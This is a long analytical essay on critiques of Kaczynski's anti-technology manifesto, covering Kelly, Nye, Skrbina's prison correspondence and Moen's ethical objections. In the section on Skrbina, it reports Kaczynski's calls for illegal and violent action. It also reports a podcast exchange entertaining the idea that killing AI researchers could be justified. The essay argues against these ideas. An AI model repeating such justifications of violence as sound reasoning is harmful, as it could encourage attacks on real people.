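A better test would look at people who can refuse a technology together, such as the Amish, whom Kelly describes in his next chapter. Their bishops often let an enthusiast try a new device while the neighbours watch how it affects the community, provided he gives it up if they decide against it. Some Amish acquired credit cards this way, ran into debt, and had to give them up when the elders ruled against them. In the talk with Myers, Kelly said that very few Amish leave for good, although the young may live like outsiders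 for a while before they decide. He also said that Amish life limits what people can become, since a girl will be a housewife and mother, and a boy won't become a mathematician or play in a symphony.

The Amish pose a problem for both men's arguments. Many of them prefer a supportive community to a wider range of options, and Kelly's account of freedom gives no reason to expect this, although leaving such a community must itself be hard. The Amish have also given up a technology after adopting it, while Kaczynski wrote that progress within a society can never be reversed. He could reply that the Amish live inside a larger industrial society, and that many of them ride to work in hired vans.

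### The alternative nobody wants

Kelly also argues that billions of people are fleeing the paradise Kaczynski offers. He read the literature of the anarcho-primitivists, who want to end civilisation, and found much more about bringing down power lines than about life afterwards. One of them, Derrick Jensen, told him that no new alternative was needed because tribal life had worked for tens of thousands of years. Kelly replies that people can't picture a life of stone and fur that they would like, and that nobody creates what they can't imagine. He adds that the primitivists use fast computers and drink coffee while writing their attacks on civilisation.

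Kaczynski would have allowed farms and village crafts, so this isn't quite his position. But that does little to help his argument, because the migrants Kelly describes are leaving small farming villages.

Kelly notes that even Kaczynski bought snowshoes, sweatshirts and plastic buckets for his cabin, and restocked his food at supermarkets. In 2009 Kelly concluded that Kaczynski had been "either incapable" of supporting himself without civilisation or unwilling to do so. In the book, Kelly says only that he was unwilling. The difference matters because a man who wanted to leave the system but couldn't would be evidence for the manifesto's claims about dependence.

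The deaths from a collapse are a much stronger objection. Kelly expects billions of city dwellers to die within months, and he credits Kaczynski with admitting this when other radicals avoided it.

### Who steers, and whose choices grow

Kirkus Reviews thought this defence of technology was the strongest part of the book, but said readers would have to take the technium on faith. The historian David Nye rejected the idea in his 2011 review for American Scientist. He wrote that almost all historians of technology would deny that technology wants anything, since a tool is inert until people decide how to use it. He also called it dangerous to believe that progress drives itself, because people who do will see little point in regulation or oversight, and will either get out of technology's way or, like Kaczynski, fear it.

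A belief can have bad effects and still be true, so this doesn't refute Kelly. It also makes him sound more passive than he is. Kelly wants people to try new technologies early, assess them continually and move them to better uses. In the talk he says that spraying DDT over cotton fields was a terrible use of it, while spraying it around houses to stop malaria is a good one. But somebody has to make and enforce that distinction, and Kelly also claims that the technium's power to change people now exceeds their power to change it. Nye asked why anyone should expect choices to expand if the machinery is taking over. Kelly has no good answer, and Kaczynski's gloomier conclusion fits the premise better.

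Nye also recalled that the Japanese adopted the gun and then gave it up for several centuries. If that is right, it counts against both Kelly's claim that technological progress is inevitable and Kaczynski's claim that it is irreversible.

Other reviewers questioned whose options Kelly was counting. In The Society Pages' *The Unabomber Was Only Half Right* (2012), written for the blog Cyborgology, David Banks asked who the "we" was that Kelly said was living better, and whether it included the Chinese sweatshop workers who assemble iPads. Morozov noted that mobile phones had also increased the options of Kenyan policemen, who could now take bribes by phone and were harder to catch. Even a friendly reviewer, in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), thought Kelly understated how monopolies and captured regulators can distort technological progress.

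Banks extended the complaint to Kaczynski, arguing in The Society Pages review that both men write so abstractly that important distinctions disappear. Kaczynski treats technology as an alien invader of nature, while Kelly treats it as nature's continuation, and neither looks at who designs a particular machine, who profits and who breathes the fumes. This seems right, and it helps explain how the two could agree so closely about the system and draw opposite conclusions, since such general claims are very hard to check against any particular case. Banks goes too far, though, when he says that Kelly's one clear suggestion is to leave technology alone.

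### Kaczynski answers the "techies"

Kaczynski replied from prison in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. In a passage that also circulates separately as *The techies' wet-dreams* (Kaczynski, 2016), he attacks technologists who treat speculation about a coming utopia as near certainty. His main target is the hope of living for ever. He names Kurzweil and Kelly, whose writing he calls so vague that it borders on the meaningless. He doesn't mention Kelly's chapter on him there or answer the argument from migration.

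That hope is Kurzweil's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil was still predicting in 2024 that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life for each year that passed. When someone asked whether anyone in the audience would live to 500, he said "Absolutely." Kaczynski's notes on the three forms of immortality he attacks cite Kurzweil and some journalists, but never Kelly. On The Technium, Kelly had teased forecasters for placing the great breakthrough just inside their own lifetimes.

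The argument is about what Kaczynski calls self-propagating systems. Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, defines these as systems that tend to promote their own survival and propagation, either by growing or by producing new systems with some of their traits. Organisms are the obvious example, but he also includes governments, corporations and labour unions. The argument runs as follows:

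1. Suppose that technology will be able to keep people alive indefinitely, whether in their own bodies, as hybrids of human and machine, or as minds copied into computers.
2. It doesn't follow that anyone will do it. The world could already feed and protect everybody, but competing systems won't give up an advantage for the sake of philanthropy.
3. In the long run, systems look after people only while people are useful. To survive, people must offer a better balance of benefit to cost than any machine. That is difficult, because they need food, housing, education and sleep.
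4. Governments now support many people who can't work, but only because they still need the majority, who feel compassion and expect to grow old themselves. Once machines make everyone superfluous, this reason disappears.
5. Hybrids and copied minds face the same test. Competition will replace their human parts with cheaper artificial ones, and remove love, compassion and the desire for freedom wherever these get in the way.
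6. Even the altered survivors will compete with one another, and nearly all of them will lose.

This argument improves on the passage Kurzweil had quoted in two ways. In that passage, the fate of the masses depended on whether the elite was ruthless or kind, but now the elite is expendable too, so its kindness can't save anyone for long. The argument also answers Kurzweil's proposal that people keep up by merging with machines, because a merged person survives only by shedding whatever uses more resources than its replacement would. It bears on Kelly as well, although Kaczynski doesn't apply it to him. If the technium has ends of its own, it may widen human choices only for as long as it needs human beings. A reviewer for The Tech (2016), MIT's student newspaper, found the book's case against technophiles well reasoned.

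The second step is sound, and anyone who promises immortality should have to say who will fund it and for whom. Kaczynski is less convincing when he says that natural selection "guarantees" selfish behaviour. Selection works reliably on large populations with many failures, but there are only a couple of hundred states, and their citizens can change a state's policies without the state dying. In a note, he admits that systems sometimes act against their own interests for good ends, but he calls these exceptions insignificant without giving evidence. He also doesn't consider that the pressure depends on how much of a society's resources go to supporting its people. If machines made a society enormously rich, that share might be so small that ruthless rivals would gain very little by abandoning their own people.

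Another part of the argument is circular. Kaczynski says that machines needn't understand art, conversation or human nature to make people superfluous, because those skills will have no use "if humans are to be eliminated anyway". This assumes that people will be eliminated, which is the point in question. While people are still workers, customers or voters, a system that understands them has an advantage over one that doesn't. Kaczynski argued this way to avoid relying on machines with general intelligence, because he doubted that the leading systems would ever need such machines enough to pay for them. Companies have since spent enormous sums on building them, so his argument could now do without both the doubt and the circular step.

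Kaczynski's evidence is also thin. He supports the claim that systems are growing callous with press reports of pension cuts and rising poverty, mostly from the years after the 2008 financial crisis. When a later report showed household incomes rising, he attributed it to the economic cycle and predicted another fall. Finally, he compares people with other species, nearly all of which have died out. Many species last for millions of years, so he argues that rapid change speeds up extinction. In a note he admits that he has no explicit authority for this and is "betting" that most evolutionary biologists would agree. Elsewhere he complains that the technologists have evidence about gadgets but none about the future of society, yet his own forecast lacks that evidence too.

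Kaczynski ends by calling the technologists' outlook a religion, "Technianity". He likens the Singularity, when progress becomes explosive, to Judgment Day, and the technologists to the elect, who expect eternal life. A belief can resemble a religion and still be correct, though Kurzweil's confidence makes the comparison tempting. Kaczynski also compares Judgment Day to the Marxists' revolution, but doesn't mention that he had himself predicted a great collapse, brought on by a committed minority, after which people would be free.

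## David Skrbina's correspondence with Kaczynski

David Skrbina, who taught philosophy at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus, argued with Kaczynski directly, while Kurzweil, Joy and Kelly responded to the printed text. Skrbina wrote to Kaczynski in prison in November 2003, and they went on to exchange more than 150 letters, though Skrbina's own counts are lower, at somewhat more than 100 or 120. He raised objections that the manifesto doesn't answer, helped Kaczynski publish a book, and wrote the introduction to its American edition.

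### A new course and a letter to the prison

Skrbina told the physicist Stephen Hsu how the correspondence began in a 2019 interview for Hsu's podcast, Manifold. He had doubted technology since the early 1980s, when he was studying mathematics and read Ellul's *The Technological Society*. By coincidence, he later took a master's degree in the graduate programme where Kaczynski had earned his doctorate. When he started teaching at Dearborn in 2003, he found that nobody in the University of Michigan system had ever taught a course on the philosophy of technology, so he created one.

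The readings began with the Greeks, and Skrbina thought the recent critics had to include Kaczynski. He had the manifesto but didn't know whether its author had changed his mind, or was even alive, so he sent questions to the prison. About two weeks later he got a one-page handwritten reply, and two weeks after that about 20 pages of answers. Skrbina made clear from the start that he wasn't interested in the trial or in Kaczynski's childhood, which suited Kaczynski. They still hadn't met when Hsu interviewed Skrbina.

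*Technological Slavery*, the book that came out of the correspondence, prints Kaczynski's letters from January 2004 to July 2005 but none of Skrbina's. Skrbina's objections appear only where Kaczynski quotes or paraphrases them, often as the opinions of an unnamed colleague, so Kaczynski always has the last word. Still, the letters take up more of the book than the manifesto does, and some of the objections are better than most of those Kaczynski had met in print.

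### Why not reform?

Skrbina and his colleague thought that history showed a "general pattern". A technology does harm, people eventually notice, and they settle on a compromise that brings the harm down to an acceptable level. They gave four examples, and Kaczynski answered each of them in November 2004:

- **Political oppression.** People have known about democracy since ancient Athens, but it took more than 2,000 years to become the dominant form of government. It spread because industrial democracies grew rich and won wars, often after violent revolutions of their own.
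- **Slavery.** This also lasted for thousands of years. It ended mainly because industrial economies had more efficient ways of getting people to work, and in Haiti and the American South it ended in bloodshed.
- **Sanitation.** Epidemics are bad for the system as well as for people. A solution that suits both gives no reason to expect one where their interests conflict.
- **Pollution.** Governments dealt with the smog and stinking rivers that voters could see and smell, while mercury and greenhouse gases went on accumulating.

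The last two answers are good. The first two depend on what Kaczynski calls natural selection among societies, in which practices that make a society powerful spread and the others die out. He admits this is a tautology. It doesn't show that human choices are unimportant, because they can affect which practices spread. He concedes as much about Western Europe, where a shared refusal to tolerate war has put any country that starts one at a disadvantage. In a note on slavery, he quotes an encyclopedia's statement that the fate of slavery in most of the world depended on the British abolition movement. That movement took about 50 years, not thousands, to end slavery in most of the British Empire.

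In March 2005 he sent 17 more reasons why reform would fail. One is the rule behind his answer about sanitation, that reform generally works only where the system's interests coincide with people's. In a note he admits to a grey area. The American government dealt with the labour problems of the early twentieth century only after workers turned violent, and he says the violence put reform in the system's interest. By that reasoning, any reform that people fight for hard enough serves the system, so no successful reform could count against the rule. His reasoning also supports most of the reformers' case, since it means that pressure works. Elsewhere in the letter he calls those labour reforms "adequate".

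Kaczynski's best example is nuclear weapons. They offer no benefits, he writes, their danger is obvious to everyone, and almost every thinking person wants to be rid of them, yet after 60 years they were still spreading. He asks how reform could solve subtler problems if it can't solve this one. He overstates the failure, because by 2005 the world's stockpile had fallen by more than half from its 1980s peak, and South Africa had built several bombs and dismantled them. But the weapons remain, and Skrbina's general pattern doesn't explain why.

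Kaczynski gives another reason that is harder to answer, which is that people's standards change to fit the system. The English and the Americans once kept their police weak because they saw a strong force as a threat to freedom, and hardly any respectable person now feels that way. Future generations might therefore solve their problems to their own satisfaction and live in a way that we would find degrading. This is a difficulty for anyone who measures progress by whether people are content, and also for Kaczynski, who needs some reason to prefer his own standard of dignity to future generations'.

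Kaczynski also predicted, with 99.9 percent certainty, that Skrbina's effort to limit the use of computers in schools would not succeed nationwide. In his 2010 introduction to the book, Skrbina reported that schools were "bailing out" of educational technology, citing a newspaper story about districts that had dropped laptops. Kaczynski turned out to be right, though many schools have since banned phones, a smaller reform of the same kind.

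Skrbina is inconsistent about whether the system can be reformed. In his introduction, he accepts that it can't be. But he told Hsu that countries could agree to give up technology gradually over about a century, checking on one another as they do in nuclear disarmament and penalising those that cheat. Hsu objected that a country which went first would be vulnerable to the others, and that enforcing the agreement might require the satellites and missiles that countries were supposed to give up. Skrbina replied that countries could protect their economies for a while, and that somebody would have to work out the details.

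This plan is a much larger version of Joy's relinquishment and has the same enforcement problem. It also amounts to reform, because it requires people to steer technology deliberately for a hundred years. A College of Charleston course outline, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski’s Technological Slavery (2010)*, describes Skrbina as close to accepting technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and not the other way round. A determinist cannot consistently propose a century-long plan for society to control technology.

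Skrbina admitted to Hsu that a slow, rational process was unlikely. He expected that a disaster would have to kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people before the rest took action. Kaczynski had already explained to him in September 2004 why even a disaster might not work. If a virus escaped from a laboratory and killed a third of the industrial world, Kaczynski argued, people would blame the laboratory, pass stricter rules, and try to get the system running again. He thought a movement would first have to teach them to blame technology as a whole.

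### What would replace the system

Skrbina told Kaczynski that a revolution needed a "positive social vision". Kaczynski agreed, though he was sure that nobody could control what happened after the collapse. He proposed the nomadic hunting-and-gathering band as the ideal and gave three reasons, mostly about recruiting. He argued that a revolution should take as its ideal the opposite of what it wants to overthrow. He also thought that people who hoped to save the museums and libraries would hesitate to wreck the system that maintains them, and that most people would rather hunt and fish than plough and thresh.

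Kaczynski didn't expect the world to go back to hunting and gathering, because no ideology would persuade people to starve when they could plant crops. He also dismissed as nonsense the claim that primitive people worked three hours a day in perfect equality. This is more candid than the manifesto, but it means the movement would ask its members to risk everything for a way of life that its founder didn't expect most of them to have.

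Skrbina suggested looking for an optimum level of technology. Kaczynski compared the choice to a light switch. People could let the system continue or destroy it, and if they destroyed it, technology would find its own level. When Skrbina protested that this would throw away art, music and literature, Kaczynski told him about a monkey trap. A monkey reaches into a bottle for a peanut and can't get its closed fist out through the neck. It won't let go, so it loses everything. Kaczynski added that machines would probably replace people or technology would transform them, and in either case nobody would care about Shakespeare. The analogy assumes that people must choose between the peanut and their freedom, which Skrbina had questioned.

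Skrbina never accepted that technology should be shut off all at once. He told Hsu that he would aim for the technology of about the year 1200, which he called early Renaissance. He said that ancient Athens had managed with less and that Socrates was a poor stonemason. He thought a gradual retreat to this level could be "relatively benign".

His own figures make that hard to believe. He told Hsu that the world had about 400 million people in 1200 and nearly 8 billion now. If the technology of 1200 could feed only as many people as it did then, the population would have to fall by 95 percent, or about 3 percent a year for a century. Better crops and a knowledge of hygiene would let more people survive, but probably not enough to make the decline gentle. When Skrbina had earlier proposed working to reduce the population, Kaczynski replied that such campaigns had failed since the 1960s and that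 even the Chinese government had had very limited success. Skrbina rejects the mass deaths that Kaczynski openly accepted, but he hasn't found a way to avoid them.

### Violence and the burden of proof

In September 2004 Kaczynski told Skrbina that illegal action would be "indispensable", and that the movement should have a legal branch and an underground one, with no connection between them. He wouldn't say what the underground branch should do, because the prison wouldn't mail a letter that seemed to incite crime. In January 2005 he wrote that he certainly didn't believe a revolutionary movement had to be peaceful, and that he had "simply declined to discuss the violent aspects of revolution" so that the authorities wouldn't cut off their correspondence.

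These letters contradict Skrbina's statement to Hsu's co-host that none of Kaczynski's writings had ever advocated violence. The published letters contain no instructions or direct appeals, but Kaczynski explains that this is because of the prison censor. Another essay in the book, "Hit Where It Hurts", breaks off with a note that the rest is unsuitable for publication.

Skrbina's colleague wanted proof "virtually beyond doubt" that a revolution was necessary, since it would be so extreme. Kaczynski replied that he didn't need even 90 percent certainty, because the possible results of continued progress, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of freedom, were so much worse than a revolution. He said nobody had applied the colleague's standard to the Second World War. He added that waiting was dangerous, because governments might by then have computers that could outwit revolutionaries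 at every step.

Kaczynski is right that people needn't be certain of a disaster before they act to prevent it. But his comparison leaves out the chance that the revolution would fail, or that the collapse would cause a disaster as bad as the one it was supposed to prevent. A successful revolution would almost certainly cause the deaths, while its benefits would depend on a forecast he wasn't especially confident of. A few weeks later he told Skrbina that he considered a worldwide physical disaster in the next few decades less likely than Joy did.

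In July 2005 Kaczynski asked Skrbina whether people who did or funded technological research were criminals who should be punished. By then he had killed or maimed several people he put in roughly that category. The book doesn't include Skrbina's answer.

Skrbina has always said that he doesn't condone the bombings, but he was less firm when Hsu pressed him. Hsu asked whether someone who accepted that technology threatened humanity's existence would have to say Kaczynski was justified in killing people. Skrbina called this "an open question" and said a utilitarian could in principle defend killing some people to save the planet. Hsu replied that if he were as convinced of the danger as Skrbina seemed to be, he would conclude that killing AI researchers was in humanity's interest. Skrbina agreed that someone could conceivably make that argument, but thought most reasonable people would say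 there was still time to act.

He conceded more than he needed to. Even a utilitarian has to show that the killings would do some good that peaceful means couldn't. Killing the owner of a computer store did nothing to slow computing, and Skrbina himself says that other writers had been publishing the same ideas for centuries.

### Kurzweil and Joy, as seen from prison

Skrbina also asked Kaczynski for his opinion of the technologists who had quoted him. After Skrbina sent him Kurzweil's essay "Promise and Peril", Kaczynski suspected that Kurzweil was "more of a showman than a serious thinker". He answered the question of what to tell people with cancer if research stopped by saying that modern life causes much of the cancer and that it would be senseless to risk the fate of the world to prolong the lives of the sick. Kaczynski at least addressed Kurzweil's best argument against abandoning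 whole fields of research, which Joy never did.

Kurzweil had contrasted modern lifespans with those in preindustrial Sweden, where men and women lived about 34 years on average. Kaczynski objected that the figure mostly reflected deaths in childhood. He took from Rousseau the claim that half of French children died before the age of eight, guessed that they died at three on average, and solved for *A*, the average age at death of everyone else:

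0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × *A* = 34, so *A* = 65

The general point is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the French figure Kaczynski borrowed. If 40 percent of the children died instead of 50, *A* falls to about 55. Kaczynski called the estimate crude and said he wasn't treating the deaths of so many children as trivial.

In his letters to Skrbina, Kaczynski was more certain that machines would surpass human intelligence than he later was in *Anti-Tech Revolution*. The brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, he wrote, so people should be able to duplicate it and then improve on it. He guessed that this would happen significantly later than 2029, the date he attributed to Kurzweil, because experts in 1970 had wrongly predicted it within 15 years. His guess now looks much less likely to be right than Kurzweil's date.

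Joy's article left Kaczynski "unimpressed". He thought that Joy probably had the technical facts right but was naive about how societies work, and he found the appeal to scientists' consciences almost funny. He thought the article's one use was that a distinguished technologist's fear might help persuade other people that the danger was real.

### From Xenia to Feral House

Skrbina (2015) writes in *On the Question of Technological Slavery* that he and Kaczynski spent two years from 2006 looking for an American publisher, without success. In 2008, Xenia, a small Swiss firm, published French and English editions. It printed only 400 copies of the English edition, *The Road to Revolution*, and didn't distribute it in the United States. The book's contents page shows that it already included Kaczynski's letters to Skrbina.

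Feral House, a small American press, published a revised and enlarged edition in 2010 as *Technological Slavery*. Kaczynski complained that the Swiss edition had been full of errors. He disliked the new title and expected to find the publisher's promotion offensive, but he cooperated because he wanted a corrected text in print. He was "deeply dissatisfied" with the book, which he called an unorganised collection. He had hurried because a federal prosecutor had proposed confiscating all his papers, including those in libraries, and because new prison rules might cut off his mail. Neither he nor Skrbina made money from the book. Encyc's wiki entry *Theodore John Kaczynski* lists a fourth edition in 2022, the first volume of a set, with Skrbina as editor.

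The Feral House edition opens with the publisher's note that uses Joy as a recommendation. The note replaces Joy's phrase "in this single passage" with "in [Kaczynski's writing]". Square brackets normally mark a clarification that keeps the original meaning, but here they turn a concession about three paragraphs of the manifesto into one about everything Kaczynski wrote, including a book's worth of essays and letters that Joy couldn't have read in 2000. Readers can't tell that the original was narrower unless they check the Wired article.

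The note also mentions Kurzweil but doesn't quote him. His book concedes much more than Joy's article does, so an accurate quotation from it would have served the publisher better than an altered one from Joy.

Nothing suggests that Kaczynski or Skrbina changed the quotation. Kaczynski's own foreword cites Joy fairly, as one of several respectable people who feared where technology was heading. Oddly, though, the book begins by presenting Joy as an admirer, and some 250 pages later Kaczynski calls him naive.

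### "Do we dignify Kaczynski unduly?"

In *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, his introduction to the Feral House edition, Skrbina (2010) asks readers to firmly separate Kaczynski's crimes from his argument. He says that an argument is no weaker because it comes from a maximum-security cell, and that the press had spent years discussing Kaczynski's upbringing and mental state to avoid discussing his ideas. He is especially critical of Kirkpatrick Sale, from whom he had expected better, for taking a rare chance to review the manifesto and using it to complain about the prose.

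Skrbina then asks whether publishing Kaczynski dignifies him too much. His first answer is that prisoners have a right to speak, which is true but doesn't mean a philosopher should help them find a publisher. His second answer is better. American television had broadcast a documentary about Mark David Chapman, who murdered John Lennon, although Chapman had nothing of value to say. Skrbina thought it was much more important to hear from a man whose ideas challenged the modern world view. He grants that reading Kaczynski may dignify him, but says it also dignifies our children and the natural world, which will bear the consequences if we ignore the problem.

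This argument depends on whether Kaczynski has something to say that readers can't get elsewhere. Skrbina says he does, partly because no earlier critic had called for revolution as Kaczynski does. Yet a page earlier Skrbina quotes the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed "war to the death" against machines and wanted every one of them destroyed. A few years later, in a reply to two of Kaczynski's critics, Skrbina called Butler the first to demand a revolution and Kaczynski "only the latest" in a line of radicals. He also told Hsu that these were very old ideas in a modern setting, which weakens the case for getting them from a murderer.

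Skrbina reduces the case against technology to five steps. Human beings evolved with simple tools. Modern society is radically different and puts unprecedented stress on people and on nature. The stress will get worse until the system has completely moulded people to its needs. Nobody can reform the system. Therefore it must end. "The logic is sound," he writes, and invites readers to challenge the premises. But the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that ending the system would be less bad than living with it, and most of Kaczynski's critics reject that premise.

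Skrbina's introduction also leaves out the power process. When Skrbina asked in 2004 for the core reason things were getting worse, Kaczynski began with evolution, but said the most important mismatch between people and modern life was their lack of serious goals that they could reach by their own efforts. The introduction dwells instead on obesity, headaches, depression, and the possible dangers of mobile phones, which are easier for a defender of technology to answer because medicine might cure them. Kaczynski had told Skrbina that even if the system cured most mental illness and cleaned up the environment, people would still be as powerless as well-kept pets.

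Some of Skrbina's evidence is weak too. He told Hsu that depression seemed not to have existed in ancient Greece, where people "didn't even have a word" for it. Hsu's co-host doubted the inference. The premise is also doubtful, since Greek physicians called long-lasting fear and despondency melancholia.

Skrbina doesn't always follow his own rule about judging arguments apart from their authors. When the co-host brought up the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined, Skrbina answered partly that people like Pinker are apologists who benefit from technology. His introduction calls Kaczynski's tactics deplorable, but it also describes the crimes sympathetically, saying that hikers and the Forest Service had pressed in on Kaczynski's cabin in "a kind of war" and that he "began to defend himself".

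### The helicopter near Jalalabad

In October 2013 The American Reader, a literary magazine, published an essay on Kaczynski by Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin. Skrbina's reply didn't appear until 2015, on the website of The Wildernist. It begins with an attack near Jalalabad, Afghanistan, earlier in October 2013, in which an American helicopter crew killed five people sitting outside on a hot evening. NATO said at first that no civilians had died, while local officials said all five were civilians and three were children. Skrbina points out that the crew killed more people in an instant than Kaczynski did in 17 years, and asks why hardly anyone was outraged.

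The comparison raises a fair question about how people judge killing by states. Fulano made a similar comparison with General Powell in 1996, but at least admitted that it was inadequate. If the local officials were right, the deaths in Afghanistan deserved far more attention than they got. But someone who accepts this can condemn both those killings and Kaczynski's, so the comparison gives no reason to think better of him.

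Comparing Kaczynski to an American pilot who killed Afghans gives even less reason to think better of the manifesto. By Skrbina's own rule, Kaczynski's crimes are irrelevant to the argument, so making them look smaller can't strengthen it. The number of people the pilot killed has no bearing on whether technology forms a single system or whether people need the power process.

Skrbina also treats the two cases differently. He says there was nothing to be gained from the deaths in Afghanistan, whereas Kaczynski's actions, "deplorable though they may have been", led to the publication of the manifesto. This counts the publicity in Kaczynski's favour, which Skrbina would have to justify. He concludes that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won". But the bombings appalled people for years before anybody had heard of a manifesto. Kaczynski also won little, since he wanted to bring down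 industrial society and it kept growing until he died in prison.

### Sparring partner and advocate

Kaczynski valued the exchange. In 2005 he complained that intellectual reviews almost never mentioned the problem of technology, and said how pleased he was to have found two intellectuals who took it seriously. In the foreword to the book, he thanks Skrbina for questions and arguments that made him write down ideas he had been developing for years. Skrbina became something like a friend to Kaczynski, distributed his writings, and defended them in public. NBC News' *Tech vs. society* described a packed session at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, "What Can We Learn From the Unabomber?", where Skrbina appeared with Peter Ludlow, a philosopher at Northwestern University.

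This role has attracted criticism. Skrbina told The Chronicle of Higher Education that Kaczynski had "a noble cause" and that, if the threat to the planet proved real, Kaczynski would undoubtedly have been right. In the same interview, which supplied the headline for the Washington Examiner's *Mich. Prof*, he called Kaczynski "potentially a savior". The headline is hostile, but the quotations are consistent with Skrbina's later comment to Hsu that nobody yet knows whether the killings were justified.

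In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen describes Skrbina as the only academic philosopher who had discussed Kaczynski's ideas in any detail, and as "very sympathetic" to them. He complains that, as a result, a great many people knew the ideas but nobody had criticised them carefully. This is a little unfair, because Skrbina and his colleague raised several serious objections in their letters. But the book includes only Kaczynski's replies, and its introduction makes little use of the objections.

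Hsu raised the sharpest objection with Skrbina in person. Kaczynski had killed people to draw attention to his ideas, and could hardly have hoped for more than a philosopher at a leading university who would publish books with him. Hsu said that Skrbina was, in some sense, the instrument Kaczynski had been trying to create. Skrbina replied that the ideas weren't really Kaczynski's and that the crimes were a separate matter. But a few minutes later he said that some unwelcome ideas "only come to light through these sorts of extreme actions", which is very close to what Kaczynski wrote in paragraph 96.

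## Philosophers assess the manifesto's argument

Skrbina had invited readers to challenge the premises of Kaczynski's argument. The Norwegian bioethicist Ole Martin Moen did so in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, which the journal Bioethics published in 2019. Moen thinks Kaczynski's conclusion depends much less on his facts than it seems to. He thinks it depends on ethical standards that Kaczynski never states or defends, and that technology could hardly meet.

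### Moen's version of the argument

Moen summarizes the manifesto's main steps and adds several claims from Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*. Kaczynski argues that societies can't steer themselves, because control requires prediction and small causes can have large, unforeseeable effects. Groups that hold back lose to their competitors, so a country that gives up fossil fuels leaves more for its rivals. He thinks a revolution against technology should be easier than the socialist revolutions were, because it has a simple aim and a clear test of success, and nobody could undo it once the machines were gone. In his view, a small group of people ready to die should wait for a crisis and then proceed without scruples, even at the risk of nuclear war.

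Moen doesn't number the steps, but the argument he attributes to Kaczynski is roughly this:

1. Technology has made human life much worse, because it has taken away people's control over their lives and their need to struggle for a living.
2. If industrial society continues, humanity will either die out or end up like the contented, managed population of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.
3. Both outcomes are so bad that they are worth avoiding at any cost.
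4. Reform can't avoid them.
5. People should therefore bring industrial society down by any means necessary, including violence.

The last step goes further than the manifesto, which says the revolution may or may not involve violence. Moen gets the stronger version from *Anti-Tech Revolution*, where Kaczynski recommends suicide bombers and the assassins of the Russian Revolution as sources of inspiration.

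Moen ignores *Technological Slavery*, partly because Kaczynski was unhappy with it and partly because he found that the later book treats all its ideas in more detail. This was an unfortunate choice for a paper about ethics, because *Technological Slavery* includes an essay, "Morality and Revolution", in which Kaczynski lists some principles of fairness, among them that people may harm those who have harmed or threatened them. The essay doesn't explain how to weigh a longer life against a loss of autonomy, so Moen's main complaint would probably still stand. But if he had considered the essay, he couldn't have written that Kaczynski is "never explicit about his ethical standards".

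### Counting only the harms

Moen first objects that Kaczynski counts only technology's harms. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, every country had a standard of living comparable to that of sub-Saharan Africa today. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since then, thanks to advances such as fertilisers, sewers, antibiotics and vaccines. Reading glasses, pianos and trains have also enriched billions of lives.

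Kurzweil and Kelly had already made this objection. It also appears in an article published the year after the manifesto, according to an abstract from NCJRS (1996), the US Justice Department's library service. Moen adds to it by asking why Kaczynski leaves out the benefits. Kaczynski might have thought that everyone already knew about them, but Moen suspects that he gave them little or no value.

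A third possibility is that someone who ranks freedom above a long life, as Kaczynski does, can admit that antibiotics are a real benefit and still want to give them up. Moen lists freedom among the things Kaczynski might ultimately value, but complains that Kaczynski never explains why technology threatens freedom and can't enhance it. That complaint is unfair, because much of the manifesto is an attempt to explain this. The explanation may be wrong, but a critic has to answer it.

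### Disease and the nuclear plant

Moen's best evidence for his suspicion comes from paragraphs 68 and 69, where Kaczynski says that modern people are helpless against many threats, such as nuclear accidents and carcinogens in food. Kaczynski concedes that "primitive man" was helpless against disease, but says that primitive man could accept the risk stoically. Disease, he writes, "is part of the nature of things, it is no one's fault", whereas other people impose the modern threats.

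Moen asks why people today can't be stoical too. If stoicism takes away the badness of disease, it should also take away the badness of a nuclear accident. He concludes that Kaczynski can consider one of two equally hopeless situations much worse than the other, depending on whether technology or nature caused it. This would explain why Kaczynski worries about power plants failing but not about rains failing, and about oppressive bureaucracies but not oppressive tribes.

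A defender of Kaczynski has a better reply than Moen allows for. In paragraph 69, Kaczynski contrasts threats that nobody chose with threats that come from other people's decisions, and concludes that the second kind leaves people frustrated, humiliated and angry. This is quite plausible as a claim about psychology. Rousseau wrote in *Emile* that people patiently endure the necessity of things but not the ill will of others. It is also plausible as a moral claim. Suppose one farmer loses a crop to drought and another loses an equal crop to a landlord. They are equally hungry, but the landlord has also wronged the second farmer, and advising that farmer to be stoical would be advising submission. Many political philosophers think that living at the mercy of someone else's decisions is a distinct harm, whatever those decisions are.

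This reply makes the asymmetry respectable, but Kaczynski needs more than that, for three reasons.

First, although being wronged makes a harm worse, a child's death from diphtheria is a serious harm even though nobody has wronged the child. To show that industrial life is worse overall, Kaczynski would have to show that the humiliation of depending on distant officials outweighs all the early deaths that industry has prevented, and he doesn't try to.

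Second, people imposed harms on one another long before industry. Kaczynski could reply that someone in a small band can argue with the person responsible, but while that would be true of some members, it probably wouldn't be true of a captive or a small child. Kaczynski knew that such societies were not idyllic, and Moen cites the essay in which Kaczynski attacks the anarcho-primitivists for pretending otherwise.

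The third problem is that his own revolution would turn natural harms into imposed ones. Once people know how to prevent diphtheria, a group that burns the medical books is responsible for the deaths that follow. The survivors could reasonably feel frustrated, humiliated and angry about a decision they had no part in. Their great-grandchildren might be stoical again, but it would be odd to hope for this, since it depends on their forgetting that vaccines existed.

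So Moen is right that the premise can't support the conclusion, although Kaczynski's version of it is less strange than Moen's.

### The option to leave

Moen also thinks that Kaczynski sees technology as contaminating even what it leaves alone. In paragraph 73 Kaczynski admits that no law stops people from going to live in the wild. Moen expects this to count in industrial society's favour, especially as Kaczynski had lived in the wild himself. But according to Moen, Kaczynski answers that the opportunity is worthless because society gives it to people and so keeps them "on a leash". Moen concludes that industrial society "simply cannot win".

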